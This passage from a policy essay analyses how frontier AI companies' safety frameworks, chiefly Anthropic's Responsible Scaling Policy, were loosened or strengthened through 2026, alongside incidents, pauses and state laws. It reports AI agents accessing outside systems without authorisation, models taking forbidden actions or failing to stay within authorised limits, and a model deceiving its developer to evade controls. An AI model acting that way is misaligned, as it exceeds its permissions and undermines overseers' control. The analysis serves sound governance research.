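| 2.2 (May 2025) | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Rules | Looser |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No unconditional pledge to pause | Rules | Looser |
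| 3.0 | Regular public reports on the risks of its models | Enforcement | Stricter |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | A separate trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Enforcement | Stricter |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Full risk reports go to at least 200 staff, instead of everyone with regular clearance | Enforcement | Looser |
| 3.4 | Public notice of anything removed from a risk report | Enforcement | Stricter |

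Counting the rows would be misleading, because the pledge to pause mattered more than most of the others put together.

Version 2.2 shows how hard it can be to tell erosion from a reasonable correction. Anthropic's security standard for dangerous models had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. This is plausible, but the change took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. An outsider could reasonably wonder whether the company had found the original standard too hard to meet in time.

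### The end of the pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, calls it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now said it could not follow its strictest safety recommendations alone, and presented them as advice for the whole industry.

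Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

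1. If Anthropic has such a model or will have one soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

2. If every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it at least matches them.

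A single careless rival with an equally capable model could therefore release Anthropic from both commitments. In April Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. The policy now says the company would "strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to Anthropic.

Critics objected to losing a promise they had relied on. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some of them now considered any AI company's safety promises worthless.

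The old pledge was less firm than these critics remembered. Version 2.2 already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. Version 3.0 made this exception the general approach.

Even so, the change fits the definition of erosion. Anthropic weakened a rule without claiming that the danger had fallen. It argued that keeping the rule might not make the world safer, which could be true even as the danger grew. Stelling and colleagues credited Anthropic, unlike Google DeepMind and xAI, with explaining itself at length.

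Version 3.0 also added duties. Anthropic must publish a list of safety goals and grade its own progress on them. It must state in its risk reports whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

### Whether companies followed their own frameworks

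A company can also leave a promise unchanged and fail to keep it. Anthropic (2026), on the web page where it records updates to its policy, lists four ways in which it fell short of the first version:

- It completed one round of evaluations three days late.
- It changed its tests of whether a model could act independently without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they could have underestimated its abilities.
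- In one area its tests were not designed to provide the safety margin that the policy required.

Anthropic judged that none of these had created much risk, which seems fair for the three-day delay. The missing techniques are more worrying, because a test that underestimates a model's abilities can make a dangerous model look safe. There could also have been failures that Anthropic did not notice or report.

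The company then rewrote several of the rules it had broken. It doubled the time between evaluations, saying the three-month deadline had led staff to test often rather than well. It also dropped the fixed safety margin because nobody could yet measure one reliably. Both reasons are credible, but a company that relaxes every rule it fails to meet will always appear to comply. Anthropic seems to have recognised this problem, and says in its current policy that it will try not to make its safety goals easier simply because it cannot achieve them.

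xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them, according to Stelling and colleagues.

Anthropic has kept at least some of its newer promises. It published its first risk report in February 2026 and followed it with *Risk Report* (2026) in August, roughly the longest interval the policy allows. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

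Anthropic also met one of its public safety goals almost three months early. It had promised to build an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders who compete for its rewards. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company compared the two and declared the goal complete on 6 October. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had published the goal and the deadline in advance, so anyone could have seen if it had missed them.

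### The incidents and pauses of 2026

From July 2026, several developers disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, had accessed outside computer systems without authorisation. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* reports that Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) states that OpenAI, Google and Meta have also reported models taking actions their developers had not expected or had forbidden, and that none of these incidents had serious consequences. They were precursors, because similar actions by a more capable system could have done great harm.

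OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run for longer, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

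More incidents followed at OpenAI. In late September, AP reported that the company had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

| Response | How long it lasted |
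|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training aimed at release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI held back its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic stopped outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September | No end date announced at the time |
| OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced at the time |

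These responses made the companies more cautious for a time but did not change the text of any framework. OpenAI may have paused partly because its own rules require safeguards during the development of the most dangerous models.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. To strengthen enforcement, it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures would fill gaps. Of the six companies, only OpenAI had scored above 25 per cent for board oversight in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues. But the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

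Anthropic had already gone somewhat further by promising, on 12 September, to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They had begun work by late November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei 2026). They could notice if daily practice fell short of the written policy, which someone reading only the policy could not do.

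The companies still control much of what outsiders learn. In a separate project, METR reviewed the pace of Anthropic's research and published its findings on 5 November. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the company had redacted much of the report and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

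Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet legal requirements such as California's. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complained in October that this framework was weaker than the main policy and had no binding rules on models that Anthropic uses only internally. According to thezvi, Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticisms by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including a delay to its Mythos model. The list is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's conduct, but it does not oblige the company to make similar choices in future.

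### The threshold Anthropic reached in November

Anthropic's policy had its most important test so far in November 2026, over the threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

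$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

In July, Anthropic had said that AI would not cross this threshold merely by offsetting a slowdown. If progress without AI's help fell from a ninefold to a threefold gain a year, and AI tools brought it back to ninefold, AI would have doubled the rate of progress (two threefold gains in a year instead of one). The threshold would still not count as crossed, because overall progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic argued that in such a case there would be little reason to expect progress to keep accelerating.

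Anthropic declared that it had reached the threshold only four months after changing it, though a critic might have suspected that the change was meant to avoid this. On 2 November it told investors that it might soon reach the threshold, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. In a filing on 10 November, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it said that it had done so, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

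The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, but together they leave some of the company's duties unclear. The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic had not said that it had such a model. The company's promises to delay can apply earlier, when such a model is imminent.

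The February rewrite changed what reaching the threshold requires of Anthropic. Under the original policy, the company would have had to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. It now recommends that all developers at this point be able to argue strongly that even a team backed by a leading state could not steal their models and cause a catastrophe, but its own promises are to do ambitious security research, keep complete logs of its AI development, and systematically test its models' behaviour. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee the safety of such advanced AI on its own.

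The danger may also have been growing while the frameworks changed. According to ETV Bharat, METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a company has half as long to find a problem in one model before the next one arrives, so even an unchanged framework could give less protection than it used to.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

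Anthropic's policy probably did not require this delay, which came nine months after the company removed its pledge to pause. Amodei wrote that leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic would have had trouble showing that no competitor was close behind. If its lead were three months, a six-week delay would give up almost half of it.

Amodei still thought that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable". He called for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and limit how fast AI could improve itself. Until such laws exist, Anthropic can end its delay whenever it chooses. It plans to review its progress in January and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied, according to Dima.

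## Does the lack of a founding disaster make AI frameworks fade faster?

If self-regulation gets its strength from the memory of a disaster, the AI companies' safety frameworks ought to be fragile, because the people who wrote them had no disaster to remember. The argument runs like this:

1. No disaster lies behind the frameworks.
2. The memory of a disaster slows the weakening of self-regulation.
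3. Nothing in AI does this as well.

Therefore the frameworks weaken faster than a programme such as INPO's.

Nobody seems to have published exactly this argument, though Trout comes close. He thinks AI companies have incentives to take too little care, including a race for market share, and are prone to the overconfidence common in young industries. An AI accident on the scale of Three Mile Island would damage every developer's reputation, but each developer has little reason to spend money protecting the others. These are good reasons to expect weak self-regulation, but they don't show that it gets weaker over time.

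In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw more hopeful lessons from aviation and nuclear power. They examined voluntary safety programmes in both industries and concluded that such programmes could be important in AI. They made five recommendations to industry consortia, such as the Frontier Model Forum, and two to national regulators. Their advice assumes that companies can strengthen self-regulation without waiting for an accident.

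*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Such comparisons have many critics, who object that AI has far more uses than a nuclear weapon, is harder to detect and changes faster. Hatz replies that these differences can make a comparison useful, since it may reveal why a nuclear remedy would fail in AI. The differences are also reasons to doubt that a half-life estimated from rockets or flood insurance would apply to an AI company.

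A programme with no founding disaster has no memory of one to lose. In the earlier notation, *d* is zero, so effort would stay at *b*, the level that ordinary incentives produce. AI companies' safety effort can fade only if something else had raised it above that level, such as their founders' fear of advanced AI or the companies' wish to look responsible. The argument that AI frameworks fade faster therefore holds only if these motives fade faster than the memory of a real accident.

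### Three meanings of "faster"

People who expect AI frameworks to fade faster could mean that safety effort starts lower, declines over a shorter time, or ends up lower. In the earlier model of fading, these correspond respectively to the starting level *A*, the half-life *h* and the remaining level *F*. The table compares an industry that had a disaster with three versions of an AI industry that did not.

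| Case | Start | *h* (years) | *F* | After 5 years | After 10 years | Share lost in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding disaster | 100 | 5 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Weaker start only | 50 | 5 | 20 | 35 | 27.5 | 45% |
| Weaker start, shorter half-life | 50 | 2.5 | 20 | 27.5 | 22 | 56% |
| Weaker start, lower remaining level | 50 | 5 | 5 | 27.5 | 16 | 68% |

A weaker start does not by itself make the decline faster. If that is the only difference between the two industries, the AI companies make less effort throughout but lose a smaller share of it. Their effort falls from 50 to 27.5 in ten years, a loss of 45 per cent, while the other industry's falls from 100 to 40, a loss of 60 per cent.

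Halving the half-life speeds up the early decline, so the AI companies lose 45 per cent of their effort in five years, against 40 per cent in the other industry. After ten years, however, the other industry has lost the larger share, because the AI companies started only 30 points above the remaining level. Lowering the remaining level reduces long-term effort the most.

If the frameworks are weak in 2033, a critic could easily mistake a weak start for rapid fading. The low scores Stelling and colleagues gave them in 2025 already suggest a weak start. Showing that the lack of a founding disaster also makes them fade faster requires a reason to expect a shorter half-life or a lower remaining level.

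### Reasons for a shorter half-life or a lower remaining level

Competition is the most obvious reason. American nuclear operators competed little when they founded INPO, whereas AI developers sell similar products to the same customers. Hatz describes Stafford and colleagues' model of technology races, in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. Safety research can even increase the risk in that model, because it encourages companies to release immature systems sooner. Trout adds that the benefits of safety research spill over to other companies, so each company has a reason to do too little of it.

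Steady competition would lower the level of effort that remains, but effort would keep falling only if competition intensified, or if the founders' concern about safety faded and counteracted it less.

The lack of insurance and shared liability should also lower the remaining level. A company worth $100 billion loses everything in an accident that causes $200 billion of damage, and it loses no more in one that causes $2 trillion. It therefore has a financial reason to make a ruinous accident less likely, since that protects it from bankruptcy, but no financial reason to make one less severe. The blogger aashishreddy overstates the problem by arguing that once damages exceed what a company can pay, further spending on safety does not reduce its expected costs.

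Trout proposes an insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover a few leading developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He doubts that one will form unless the government requires companies to buy such insurance. He would also bar a company from meeting the requirement by setting up its own insurer.

Insurance against AI catastrophes would be hard to price. As aashishreddy points out, reactor designs changed slowly and past incidents helped insurers estimate the risk, while AI systems change quickly and have no record of catastrophes. Courts might also struggle to decide how much a model contributed to, say, a biological attack that involved several other steps.

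The lack of a comparable insurer cannot explain why AI companies' frameworks have weakened since 2023, because the companies had no such insurer then either. Shared liability gives nuclear operators only a weak incentive, so the more important support that AI frameworks lack is probably a link like the one between INPO's ratings and nuclear operators' insurance premiums.

The AI industry has no body like INPO that inspects companies and shows the grades to their rivals' chief executives. Outsiders have graded the frameworks, but mostly from public documents. A company can ignore a poor grade more easily when the grader has never seen its work and no insurer uses the grade.

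Rapid growth could make AI frameworks fade faster. If a company doubled its staff every year and nobody left, after three years only one employee in eight would have been there at the start. Newcomers may not know why an early framework contained a particular clause. In Gallagher's data, flood insurance lapsed sooner in communities with growing populations. But people often join AI companies because they already worry about the technology, so growth might also bring in staff who defend the rules.

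Frequent releases are a better reason to expect AI frameworks to fade faster. Staff at Davis-Besse could see the reactor head well only during refuelling shutdowns, about every two years. A developer that releases a model every two months makes six release decisions a year, while Davis-Besse took about twelve years to make six restart decisions. If standards slip a little with each decision, as Vaughan found at NASA, they could slip much faster in AI. But frequent releases also give a company more chances to correct a mistake, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

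Competition and the lack of insurance and ratings would weaken AI self-regulation even after a disaster, so they are not direct effects of never having had one. But a disaster might have prompted the industry to build some of the missing institutions, as American utilities did when they founded INPO within nine months of Three Mile Island. If so, AI companies are at a disadvantage mainly because nothing has forced them to create a similar body, and less because of how quickly people forget.

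### Fear of accidents that have not happened

Fear of a future accident could support the frameworks just as well as the memory of a past one, and it need not fade, because an expected accident can seem closer as AI systems become more capable. In the example above, effort that started at 50 fell by 22.5 points in ten years. If growing concern about the next models added 2.25 points of effort a year, it would offset the whole loss.

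Some of the expected dangers have also become more visible. In *Trust but Verify*, a report written to guide California's new AI law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) observe that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and serious.

The physicist Leó Szilárd tried to guard against a disaster that nobody had yet seen by persuading his colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret before anyone had built an atomic bomb. Grace, in a study summarised by Hatz, found that Szilárd had limited or ambiguous success at best, although his efforts probably contributed to later censorship. The war gave governments their own reasons for secrecy, so the case is little guide to how long fear alone would have lasted.

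Fear can also weaken when the expected accident does not happen. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that models of a certain kind are dangerous, and that each release of a dangerous model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious accident. After ten releases without one, she should lower her estimate that the models are dangerous to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9^{10}}{0.5 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.5} \approx 0.26$$

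At one release every two months, this would take less than two years. Her calculation would be sound if all the models were alike. If each new model is more capable than the last, a safe record with the older ones is poor evidence that the next will be safe, but managers may still find it reassuring.

The same fear can lead companies to loosen their rules. A developer that thinks advanced AI is very dangerous may be especially anxious to stop a careless rival from getting ahead. Anthropic made a similar argument when it removed its unconditional pledge to pause. Expected danger therefore supports strict rules less reliably than it first appears, because it gives a company reasons both to slow down and to keep up with rivals.

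The incidents of 2026 might partly substitute for a founding disaster. Several companies paused work afterwards, perhaps because the incidents alarmed them. But the incidents had no serious consequences, so people could treat them as proof that the companies can contain their systems. If the results of the earlier experiments on near misses apply here, the incidents will have a lasting effect only if companies describe them to new employees as disasters that almost happened.

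California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded on 18 September by ordering state agencies to develop recommendations on compulsory outside checks, auditors who work inside AI companies, and ways to shut models down (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The state published its proposals for legislation on 18 November (Varona 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). These proposals can lapse as public interest falls, so they will add lasting support for AI frameworks only if California's legislature acts on them.

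### Laws that require a framework

Three American states have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. All three governors signed before AI companies disclosed the incidents of that summer. This counts against premise 3, because expected danger was enough to produce legislation without a founding disaster.

The laws cover companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They focus on catastrophic risks, such as a single incident in which an AI system contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The table draws on a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

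| Law | Takes effect | Yearly outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Not required | $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | Required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

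California requires a company to describe in its framework how it sets danger thresholds, protects its models from theft, uses outside assessors and manages risks from models it uses internally. The company must follow the framework and must not make false statements about doing so. It can change the framework, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.

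SB 53 therefore makes it harder for a company to abandon its framework or quietly rewrite it, but does little to stop the company from weakening its promises. Google DeepMind and xAI weakened clauses in 2025 without a clear explanation, and a company that did so now would have to give one. But the law was already in force when Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, which it did openly and with reasons.

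If the law binds Anthropic only to its separate compliance framework, the company could loosen its main policy without having to publish a reason. Other companies could protect themselves the same way, by making few promises in the binding document and more ambitious ones elsewhere.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million threshold, and 0.002 per cent for one with revenue of $50 billion. The damage to a company's reputation from a court case could still outweigh the fine.

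Illinois goes further and is the first state to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must see unredacted versions of the company's safety documents, and its fee may not depend on what it finds. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, so the public will learn more from these audits than from INPO's reviews, which are confidential.

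An audit that checks whether a company followed its own framework can miss a decline in standards. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) made this point about the audit in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. Suppose a company promises to test its models every six months, then publishes a new framework that promises a test once a year. If it keeps both promises, it passes the audit under each framework. California has two laws on auditing AI, but neither requires developers to be audited, according to Moses.

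The incident-reporting rules may also miss many precursors. Under the Illinois law, as Latham & Watkins describe it, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. An event that hurts no one can still count if a model deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If an AI agent broke into an outside computer without hurting anyone, the break-in might therefore fall outside the definition, although it could be a useful warning.

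New York has done the most to create permanent supervision. Its RAISE Act creates an office that can write further rules (Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*). The office will review companies' frameworks with a new $55 million research centre at Binghamton University (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*). On 17 November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws (National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*). These bodies could keep working after public attention moves elsewhere, and their staff will have a professional reason to notice when a company weakens a clause in its framework.

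The European Union's AI Act applies to American developers that offer their models in Europe. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes a safety framework.

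Congress could still override the state laws. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her party won both houses of Congress that month and that the new version would also add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Khan worries that Congress might cancel state laws before the federal system that replaces them can work.

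Colorado shows how quickly a state can retreat. In 2024 it passed a broader AI law, aimed mainly at systems that help make decisions about people, such as whom to hire. xAI and the federal Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with one that mainly requires companies to notify people. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Pressure from industry and the federal government explains the retreat better than forgetting does.

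### What memory, competition and politics predict

The end of Colorado's law fits a wider pattern in which rivalry and politics defeat safety measures even though people still remember the reasons for them. After the atomic bombings of 1945, governments seriously discussed placing all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The best-known proposal, the Baruch Plan, failed within a few years, while people still remembered Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study Hatz summarises, blame Cold War tensions, concern for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics.

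If memory sustains the AI frameworks, we would expect companies to tighten their commitments after an incident and loosen them as the memory fades. The company that had the incident would respond most strongly, as the coal mines that had fatal accidents did.

If competition, rather than fading memory, is the main cause, companies are likely to loosen their commitments when rivals release strong models or catch up with them, however recent the last incident was. They are also likely to be more willing to accept strict rules when those rules bind everyone. If politics is the main cause, several companies are likely to change course at about the same time, after an election or a new law.

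The weakening before July 2026 is more consistent with competition than with fading memory. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for the February rewrite, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind added clauses that refer to rivals. Those clauses make a rival's behaviour relevant to what a company may release, even if competition is also a convenient excuse.

Some changes, such as Anthropic's narrowing of its security standard and xAI's removal of its danger thresholds, seem tied to the company's own release rather than a rival's. These companies may have loosened their rules because they were about to break them or already had. That can happen in any industry, with or without a founding disaster or a close competitor.

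The pauses after the July incidents fit the memory explanation, although the companies were also under more political pressure by then. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model is harder to explain by memory, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Competition would have discouraged the delay. Fear of what more capable systems might do explains the decision better, and a wish to influence the new Congress might too.

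Dates alone will not separate these explanations, because AI companies release models so often. Suppose a company has five rivals, each of which releases four important models a year at random times. The chance that at least one of them released a model in the 30 days before any given date is

$$1 - e^{-20 \times 30/365} \approx 0.81$$

So about four in five framework changes would come soon after a rival's release even if competition had no effect on them. A better test would use the size of a company's lead. If competition matters, companies should loosen their rules more often when their lead is small. If memory matters more, companies that had incidents in 2026 should keep their rules strict for longer than companies with similar leads that had none.

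If the new state laws provide lasting support, the parts of a framework they require should survive while voluntary promises about when to pause become looser. If both weaken together, the laws are probably doing little. To test this, researchers would need to score every version of each framework by the same criteria, preferably without knowing its date or the company's name.

AI frameworks have existed for about three years, which is too short a time to settle the question. In the earlier table, the case with a shorter half-life would be at 33 after three years and the case with a lower remaining level would be at 35, a difference too small to detect with any existing score. The record since the incidents is even shorter. If their effect on the companies had a half-life of five years, it would still be at about 94 per cent of its original strength after five months.

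If companies loosen their frameworks again in 2027, fading memory with a half-life of five years will be a poor explanation, because about 90 per cent of the memory's effect should remain in the middle of that year. Either competition or politics will have outweighed the memory, or memory fades much faster in AI than in the industries researchers have measured. The comparison between companies with and without incidents could help to tell which. A slow decline would take longer to detect, since with a five-year half-life the effect of the 2026 incidents would not halve until mid-2031.
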